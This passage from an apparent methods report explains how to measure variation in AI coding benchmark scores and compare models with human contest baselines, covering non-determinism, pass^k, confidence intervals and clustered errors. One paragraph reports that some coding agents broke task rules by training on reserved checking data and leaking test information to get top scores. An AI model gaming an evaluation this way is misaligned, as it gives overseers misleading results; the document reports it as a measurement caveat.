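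Mikuriya and colleagues do not report what o3's rounds cost or how long they took, so their results can be used to compare o3 with people only by number of attempts. The human figure to compare with o3's 78% is the success rate at the same round, provided that the human versions are submissions and the curve comes from a single run.

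## How much does a model's score change from one run to the next?

In Mikuriya and colleagues' published run, o3 solved 38 of QCoder's 58 problems. They reported no repeats, and a second run might have solved 34 or 42. Other researchers have run the same model many times with the same settings. On a benchmark of 500 software tasks, scores varied by a few percentage points between runs. On a single task, repeated runs of one system differed more than the systems differed from one another. A small lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence, but a lead as large as o3's is hard to explain by luck alone.

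### Where the differences come from

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has the score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.2, the higher-scoring token has a probability of more than 99%. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can continue differently from the same point.

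At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random. The model's output often still varies between runs, contrary to what many researchers expected, because the token scores can change slightly from one request to the next.

The scores change because computers round. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same thing happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last digit, and a model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

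The order of the additions depends partly on what else the computer is doing. Companies that run models for many users process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. In a 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab argued that variation in batch size is the main reason for non-determinism at temperature 0, since the number of requests arriving at a server changes all the time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins.

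*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test of Qwen3-8B, an open model, which was given the same prompt at temperature 0, first alone and then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies. The batch of 8 produced different output from the 58th token onwards, while the batches of 32 and 128 matched the single run. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that output can change with batch size but not how often it does.

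Evidence from hosted models suggests that scores can change a lot between runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. When they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding it up, the results were the same every time.

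Besides batching, number formats and serving software can also change a model's output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched between two common 16-bit formats for storing numbers while keeping the hardware, model and prompts the same. Between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different text, depending on the model and benchmark. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines caching, in which a server reuses calculations from earlier text. It cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A researcher who uses a hosted model may not know about such changes.

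Rounding differences usually have no visible effect. They matter most when the model has no clear favourite for the next token. At temperature 0, a change in the last digit matters only when the two best tokens have almost the same score (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities hardly changed when they were close to 0 or 1, but changed significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8.

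### How one token becomes a different program

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once two runs differ in one token, their later tokens are generated from slightly different inputs, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the difference grows as the model continues.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a feature to a part of Django, a widely used Python framework, that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. Then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

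Neither phrase is better, and a person reading the two runs at token 94 could not have guessed which would succeed. For one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1, and by the 56th at temperature 0. The runs often went on for thousands of tokens, so temperature 0 delayed the divergence only a little.

### An early study of ChatGPT's programs

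In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT the same request five times for each of 829 problems from three benchmarks. They ran the five programs for each problem on the same tests and compared the outputs. The table shows the share of problems for which there was no test where all five programs gave the same output.

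| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 (the default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

Temperature 0 helped on all three benchmarks but left a good deal of disagreement.

Programs can differ without changing a model's score, because two wrong programs may be wrong in different ways. The problems in CodeContests are hard, and ChatGPT's programs passed only 16% of the tests on average. One of the five programs passed every test while another passed none on only 3.64% of the problems. On HumanEval, where the problems are easier, this happened on 39.63% of the problems. Scores therefore vary most on problems that the model can solve but doesn't solve reliably.

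Ouyang and colleagues also read 76 recent papers on code generation with language models, and only 21.1% took non-determinism into account in their experiments. ChatGPT's early models are now out of date, but researchers still often rely on one run, as in the QCoder paper.

### How to calculate the variation

The variation in a benchmark score depends on how many problems are uncertain for the model. Suppose the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average result is pᵢ. A success is 1 − pᵢ away from this average and a failure is pᵢ away from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

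pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If the results on different problems are independent, their variances add up. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance. Dividing by the number of problems, n, turns it from a number of problems into a success rate:

standard deviation of the score = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Problems that the model always solves or never solves add nothing to the sum. A problem with a 50% chance of success adds 0.25, the most any problem can add.

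Nobody has published o3's chance of solving each QCoder problem, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose a model always solves 28 of 58 problems, never solves 10, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 20. It solves 38 on average, or 65.5%, the same as o3's published result. The variances for those 20 problems add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24 of the 58 problems, which is 3.9 percentage points.

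About three-quarters of this model's runs would solve between 36 and 40 problems, so a drop of one or two problems between separate runs, like the dip in o3's refinement curve, would not be unusual. A researcher could also report very different figures from the same ten runs.

| What the researcher reports | Problems solved, out of 58 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten runs | 38 | 65.5% |
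| Best of the ten runs | about 41.4 | about 71% |
| Problems solved in at least one run (pass@10) | about 48 | about 83% |
| Problems solved in every run (pass^10) | about 28 | about 48% |

The best of ten runs is about six points above the average. This figure comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that such scores roughly follow, where the best of ten draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For the best of three runs, the expected gain is 0.85 standard deviations, or just over three points here.

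The best run and pass@10 are easy to confuse because both are favourable summaries of ten runs. The best run is the one that happened to score highest, with a single attempt at each problem, while pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

### 60,000 attempts at software tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in an existing software project. They tested three open models, each with two agent programs and at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

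The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. A researcher who ran Qwen3-32B once at temperature 0 with the agent R2E-Gym could have reported anything from 19.8% to 25.2%.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairings of model and agent, and in four of them the standard deviation was higher. Ouyang and colleagues had found that a lower temperature made ChatGPT's programs more alike. The results may differ because an agent works through many steps, so even runs that diverge late can grow further apart. Temperature 0 also made DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks, much worse. With R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 19.2% at temperature 0. Researchers who choose temperature 0 for repeatability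 may therefore measure a model at a setting that people wouldn't use in practice.

These results fit the formula. With 500 tasks and an average score of 34.4%, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points if every task had the same chance of success, and less if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points. The three models were not among the strongest of 2026, and stronger ones may vary less on the same tasks. For a model that solves 95% of 500 tasks on average, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most one point.

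Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a researcher needs to detect a real difference between two agents. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the difference, each agent needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in their tests, a two-point difference takes about 9 runs of each agent and a one-point difference about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the work. For a ten-point difference, a single run of each is usually enough.

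The formula begins with a 2 because both agents' scores vary between runs. A human average from an archive of old submissions doesn't change between runs, so comparing a model with it takes about half as many runs.

### Solving a problem every time

An average over runs doesn't show whether a model solves the same problems each time. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a problem succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k, so a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 59% chance of solving it on all five of five attempts.

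To estimate pass^k from m attempts of which c succeeded, researchers calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If four of five attempts succeed, for example, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. As with pass@k, researchers average these estimates over all the problems.

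On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. On about 37% of tasks, five attempts would therefore give both successes and failures. If the model had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and almost none of them every time. Instead, it reliably solves some tasks, reliably fails others, and gets mixed results on a large group.

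Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found an even larger uncertain group on a small benchmark for coding assistants. The benchmark has 16 scenarios, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation. A language model plays the user in each scenario twice, once relaxed and once irritable, which makes 32 items. Over five runs, GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks on 15 items every time, failed one item every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not in others.

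| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.1 had the highest success rate on one attempt in this table, but Devstral-2 had the highest rate of succeeding on all five attempts. A higher average can therefore go with lower consistency. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show which model is more dependable.

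The right measure depends on whether someone checks the model's work. A programmer who tests every program before using it can reasonably rely on pass@k, but a company that runs a model unattended on the same kind of job every night needs something closer to pass^k.

### Easy questions and strict scoring

The best models of late 2026 are much more reliable than those in the table, but strict scoring lowers their results too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent.

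Variation between runs explains only part of this drop. To count as consistent, a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. The averages for the five best models show how much each requirement lowers the score.

| Requirement | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One correct answer to one question | 96.9% |
| Four correct answers out of four to one question | 95.5% |
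| Four correct answers out of four to all four questions in a family | 85.8% |

Repeating each question lowers these models' scores by little more than one percentage point. Most of the drop comes from grouping questions into families, because one failure counts against the whole family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

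Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results probably understate how consistent models are on easy questions in general. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which rarely matters in programming.

The 86% can't be compared with a human figure, because nobody answered the same question twice. Four people answered each original question once, and 91% of their answers to the questions in the final benchmark were correct. All four were right on 86 of the 136 originals, or 63%. This measures agreement between different people rather than one person's consistency, but it suggests that strict scoring would lower human results too.

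Contest archives also can't show how often the same person would succeed on another day, because a contestant who solves a QCoder problem has no reason to solve it again from scratch. A researcher who reports a model's pass^k next to an ordinary human average therefore holds the model to a stricter standard than the humans.

### Identical runs on a single task

Employers often care about one particular job rather than an average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one such job in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The score was the probability that the finished program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents had not seen. Guessing scores 0.5, and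 the original program scored 0.7148.

Researchers combined three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for a total of 312 runs. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. Scores from repeated runs of the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so chance variation between runs affected a score more than the choice of pairing did.

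Three runs of each system, which many researchers would consider a careful comparison, can be too few to tell which system is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka worked out the result of every possible three-run comparison between two agents using the same model. The agent with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and 44% is little better than a coin toss. They estimate that detecting the largest differences they saw between agents using the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

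In a further experiment, replacing one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091. With about 150 runs of each model, this gain was seven times its standard error (the uncertainty in the difference between the averages), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in a comparison of single runs, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

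### Choosing the best run

Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reporting only the best of several runs "identifies the luckiest draw", and gives an example from her own work. One version of a system led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on one of them. When she ran both versions three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two versions had identical scores on the task where the lead had been 0.300.

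Reporting a model's best run is a bigger problem when the comparison is with a human average, because the average includes the contestants' bad days but the best run excludes the model's weaker runs. In the illustration with 58 problems, choosing the best of ten runs adds six points to the model's lead over people without any change in the model.

High scores can also come from breaking the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs (about 3%) did so. Five produced programs that trained on data reserved for checking, and the other five used information from the whole set of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages.

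Choosing the best run makes sense when the aim is to get a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making several attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the program that did best on the checking data. The median score on the unseen flights rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. This improvement is real because the user keeps the chosen program, which will perform about as well on other similar flights.

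A high score on a benchmark of separate problems doesn't carry over to the next run in the same way. If the model in the illustration solves 14 of its 20 uncertain problems in one run, it still has a 50% chance of solving each of the 20 in the next. A table can still report the best of ten runs if it labels the figure as such.

### When a lead is large enough

Averaging over many problems reduces the noise, because lucky successes on some tend to cancel out unlucky failures on others. If about a third of the problems are coin flips, as in the illustration, the standard deviation of a single run is 3.9 points with 58 problems and 1.3 points with 500. In *AgentLens*, half the items were unstable, but the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 0–100 scale. That index averages the automatic checks with five other scores, which varied less.

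In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) repeated a whole benchmark three times with seven commercial models. The models had to build 32 web applications and extend each one through a series of requests, and were graded from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average grade | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
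| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The 0.001 gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 isn't meaningful, because either could come out ahead in another run. Fable 5 leads both by more than 0.08, about three times the standard deviation of the noisier model. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but the models clearly differ in how much their scores vary, so researchers can't safely apply one model's margin of error to another.

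Single runs on the flight task were unreliable for ranking agents, but luck hardly affected whether agents beat the original program. In the main experiment, every run that kept to the rules and produced a program beat the original, because the average improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of a single run. *Beyond Reproducibility* similarly concludes that differences between models' benchmark scores are more likely to reflect the models than non-determinism.

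Averaging over problems reduces only the luck that varies from problem to problem. If a company changes its serving software in a way that makes a model worse at everything, the score for the whole run drops, and neither adding problems nor repeating the run on the same day corrects for that.

The formula limits how much o3's score on QCoder could vary by chance. Suppose o3's true average was only 40%, the same as the human average. With 58 problems, the standard deviation of a run would be at most 6.4 points, so the published 65.52% would be about four standard deviations above that average. Nothing suggests that Mikuriya and colleagues picked the best of ten runs, but even that would normally explain no more than about ten points of o3's lead of more than 25.

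The order of the weaker models is less certain. The DeepSeek model solved 17 problems in its published run and GPT-4o-mini solved 11, a difference of about ten percentage points. With one run of each, the standard deviation of that difference could be as high as eight points, so the two might have tied in another pair of runs. More runs would show which does better on these 58 problems, but they would not reduce the error from having so few problems.

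## When is a margin over the human average larger than chance?

Mikuriya and colleagues write that o3 "significantly surpasses" the average human performance on QCoder. "Significantly" can mean that the lead is large or, in statistics, that chance alone would rarely produce it. Their paper contains no calculation to show the second. This is normal in the field, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The published QCoder figures are enough for part of the calculation, but the rest needs assumptions.

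Chance affects the comparison in three ways:

- The organisers could have set 58 other problems, and o3 or the contestants might have found them harder.
- Other people could have entered the contests.
- Another run of o3 could have given a different score.

Which sources of error matter depends on the claim. If someone claims only that o3 tends to do better on these 58 problems than the programs these people submitted, variation between runs is the only source of error. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people usually care about the ability behind a score rather than the particular questions, so the choice of questions matters too. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

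### A margin of error for 38 out of 58

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here the true value is the share of problems o3 would solve if the organisers kept writing similar problems indefinitely. If a hundred researchers each drew 58 such problems, ran o3 once and calculated an interval, about 95 of their intervals would contain that share. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true value lies in a particular interval. That reading is correct for a credible interval, which Bayesian methods calculate from the data and a starting assumption about the model's ability.

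The usual calculation begins with the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For a success rate p̂ on n independent problems, it is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

o3 solved 65.52% of 58 problems, which gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the 95% interval is 65.52% plus or minus 12.2 points, or about 53% to 78%.

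The Wilson interval is more accurate on small benchmarks. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 38 successes out of 58, this gives a range of about 53% to 76%. The human average of 39.98% is far below that range, so if we treat the average as fixed, the small number of problems can't explain o3's lead.

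For the DeepSeek model, which solved 17 problems, the same calculation gives an interval of 19% to 42%. This includes the human average, so the published run doesn't show that the model is worse than the average submission. GPT-4o-mini's interval, 11% to 31%, is below the human average.

These intervals already allow for luck in the run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers to the same question. The variance of a single run's score includes both. For the model in the earlier illustration, with 20 coin-flip problems out of 58, the varying answers account for 38% of the variance. Averaging over many runs would remove that part and reduce the standard error from 6.2 to 4.9 points, but no lower. The intervals don't allow for picking the best of several runs.

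### Linked problems carry less information

The calculation so far treats the 58 problems as independent, but QCoder's problems come in series, and each contest covers only a few themes. According to IPA, the second contest covered preparing GHZ states (the "all 0 and all 1" superposition), the quantum Fourier transform and phase estimation. The third covered W states and Grover's search algorithm. A model that can apply Grover's algorithm correctly will probably solve several problems in that series, and one that can't may fail most of them.

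The loss of information depends on the size of each series, m, and on the correlation between results in the same series, ρ. If ρ is 0, success on one sub-problem says nothing about the others. If it is 1, the model solves or fails the whole series. The variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Nobody has published the correlation for QCoder. If each series has six sub-problems and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The 58 problems then carry as much information as 58/2.5, or about 23, independent ones. The normal approximation gives an interval of about 46% to 85%, and the Wilson formula gives 45% to 81%. Both intervals are still above the human average.

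*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this correlation on two other benchmarks. On GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths problem, it was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, the median correlation between tasks from the same software project was 0.034. The table applies these values to o3's score, again with six sub-problems per series.

| Correlation within a series | Equivalent number of independent problems | 95% interval for o3 (Wilson) |
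|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 53% to 76% |
| 0.034, as on SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 52% to 77% |
| 0.3, assumed | 23 | 45% to 81% |
| 0.74, as on GSM-Symbolic | 12 | 38% to 85% |

Only the last interval includes the human average. An interval would include it only if the correlation were above about 0.62, or above about 0.34 if each series had ten sub-problems. QCoder's true correlation is probably well below 0.74. Its sub-problems differ much more than variants of one maths problem do, and they get harder within a series, so a model will often solve the early ones and fail the later ones. Qiu's 0.74 also comes from averages over 16 attempts at each problem, which correlate more strongly than single attempts.

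The effect of grouping assumed here makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide, but the effect has been much larger in other studies. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how models reason in games, using many trials that share a game and a prompt. Accounting for this grouping made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

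With o3's result on each problem, researchers could estimate the effect instead of assuming it. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, calculated as

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where sᵢ is the score on problem i (1 or 0), s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different problems in the same series. If o3 tends to solve or fail a series as a whole, most of these products are positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

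### The human average has its own error

The human average would also have been different with other entrants. The standard error from this source would be 1.2 points if the 1,740 human programs were independent. It is larger because the same people wrote programs for many problems, and a strong contestant raises the average on all of them.

For a pessimistic estimate, suppose the same 30 people each wrote one program for each of the 58 problems, and their success rates had a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the human average would be 25/√30, or 4.6 points. The third contest alone had 145 participants, so the benchmark probably includes more than 30 people and the true error is probably smaller.

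The choice of problems affects the human average too. Suppose the human success rate varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average over 58 problems is then 25/√58, or 3.3 points. The errors of two independent averages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so o3's 6.2 points and the human 3.3 points would give the lead a standard error of 7.1 points.

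But the calculation with 7.1 points does not account for o3 and the contestants working on the same problems. If the organisers happened to choose an easy set, both scores would be too high, and much of the error would cancel in the difference between them.

### Comparing problem by problem

A paired comparison relies on the model and the humans having attempted the same problems. On each problem, the researcher subtracts the human success rate from the model's result. The average of these differences is the model's lead, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of problems.

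Here is an invented example with six problems.

| Problem | Model | Human success rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | +20 |
| B | 100% | 70% | +30 |
| C | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| D | 100% | 40% | +60 |
| E | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| F | 0% | 10% | −10 |
| Average | 66.7% | 45% | +21.7 |
| Standard error (points) | 21.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Treating the two averages as independent gives an error of 23.9 points for the lead. The paired error is 13.0, which is smaller than the model's own error of 21.1. The model fails the problems that people find hardest, so the difference between the model's and people's results on each problem varies less than the model's results do.

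Pairing doesn't always reduce the error. If the model had solved C, D, E and F and failed the two easiest problems, its average lead would still be 21.7 points, but the paired error would be 31.1. This can happen in quantum programming, where Cruz-Benito and Faro found that models' success rates did not always follow the order in which a course teaches the topics. The larger error is then the right one to use, because the lead depends heavily on which problems the benchmark contains.

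Questions that are hard for one language model are usually hard for another, so pairing works well when comparing two models. In Wang's example from HumanEval, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The problems that are hard for people may overlap less with those that are hard for models, so the gain on QCoder could be smaller.

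Mikuriya and colleagues published only averages, and Jarmak points out that you can't tell from two averages how the results vary together. The calculation needs o3's result and the human success rate for each of the 58 problems. The researchers must already have both, and anyone with the human submissions could recalculate the human rates.

Until then, the likely size of the error depends on assumptions. The table below starts with a fixed human average and 58 independent problems, then adds one complication per row. The human rates again have a standard deviation of 25 points between problems, and their assumed correlation with o3's results is 0.4. All intervals use the normal approximation.

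| Assumptions | Standard error of o3's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human average, independent problems | 6.2 points | 13 to 38 points |
| Human average also varies with the problems, unpaired | 7.1 | 12 to 39 |
| The same, but paired | 5.8 | 14 to 37 |
| Paired, with series of six and a correlation of 0.3 | 9.1 | 8 to 43 |
| The same, plus the error from 30 people | 10.2 | 6 to 46 |

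The lead stays above zero in every row, but its size becomes very uncertain. In the last row, o3 could be anything from slightly better than the average submission to more than twice as successful.

Pairing also can't correct for differences in what each side had to do. Jarmak planned to compare two systems, one given a modified copy of the code and the other the original, and treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks were the same in name only. On QCoder, subtracting results problem by problem removes differences in difficulty, but the contestants still have the advantage of having worked on the earlier sub-problems.

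### Miller's recommendations and the dispute over small benchmarks

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that a test of a language model is an experiment and that researchers should analyse it like one. He makes five recommendations:

1. Report a standard error with every score, using the normal approximation.
2. Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.
3. Reduce the noise in the answers by asking each question several times, or by using the model's probabilities for the possible answers.
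4. Compare two models question by question.
5. Calculate how large a difference the benchmark can detect before relying on it.

He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model being tested and can make the error larger. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every other chance becomes 0%. The answer to each question no longer varies, but the variance between questions triples.

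His fifth recommendation implies that a benchmark with 58 problems, such as QCoder, can reliably detect only large differences. In one of his examples, reliably detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions. In another, with one answer per question from each model, 198 questions are enough to detect a difference of 13.2 points. Under the assumptions of the second example, 58 questions would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. QCoder is therefore large enough to show a lead like o3's but not to rank models that are ten points apart.

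Bowyer and colleagues accept that scores need error bars but reject the normal approximation on small benchmarks. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results for models whose true ability they knew and counted how often each kind of interval contained that ability. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, based on the normal approximation, contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even on small sets.

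The normal approximation fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. If a model solved all 58 QCoder problems, the usual interval would run from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%. The choice of interval hardly matters for o3, since its score is not extreme. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, also gives o3 an interval of about 53% to 76%.

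Their objection matters more when problems are linked in groups. With few groups, Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian method that models the groups worked at every size they tried. If each QCoder series is a group of six sub-problems, the benchmark has only about ten groups.

Arawjo tested more methods on sets of 15 to 100 items and largely agrees with Bowyer and colleagues. The Wilson interval worked well for single pass rates. Nearly every form of the bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, gave intervals that were too narrow. But for paired pass-or-fail results, an older formula by Bonett and Price was much faster than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and more reliable in the worst cases. That formula suits a comparison between two models, but it doesn't apply directly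 to o3 and the contestants, because a human success rate on a problem can be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

When there are few groups, Qiu suggests keeping a simple interval but widening it by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other data. On GSM-Symbolic, with 100 problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, and widening the interval with a correlation measured on other questions raised it to 93%. For SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the error for a typical new one. Researchers could try the same on QCoder with the other four models, although Qiu warns that the correlation differs from model to model.

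### From contest entrants to programmers in general

All these intervals describe what would happen if someone drew more problems, people or runs from the same source. They don't cover differences between sources. Suppose 10,000 people had entered QCoder's contests and tried every problem, again with a standard deviation of 25 points between their success rates. The error from the choice of people would fall to a quarter of a point, but the average would still describe only contest entrants. It wouldn't show whether o3 was behind professional quantum programmers, as it would be if they solved 75% of the same problems.

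The result also depends on which human figure the researchers use. Without the programs that crashed, the human success rate is about 55%. That is inside o3's simplest interval of 53% to 76%, so with 58 problems, o3's lead over the human programs that ran could be due to chance. The same would be true if the 39.98% describes early drafts and the contestants' final versions succeeded 60% of the time.

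The statistics therefore support the fairly narrow claim that, on problems like QCoder's, o3 probably succeeds more often in one attempt than the submissions that Mikuriya and colleagues averaged. A claim about programmers in general would need results from a different group of people, which more problems or runs can't provide.

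## How should a human baseline be built and reported?

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long compared groups of people, and their methods also suit comparisons between people and AI models. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and used it to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They condensed these recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines. Their lay summary concludes that most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy. Many studies had too few people, for example, or gave people and models effectively different tasks.

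Readers often can't tell whether a baseline has these faults. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct the human studies from the papers, though the studies may have been careful.

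### What to report

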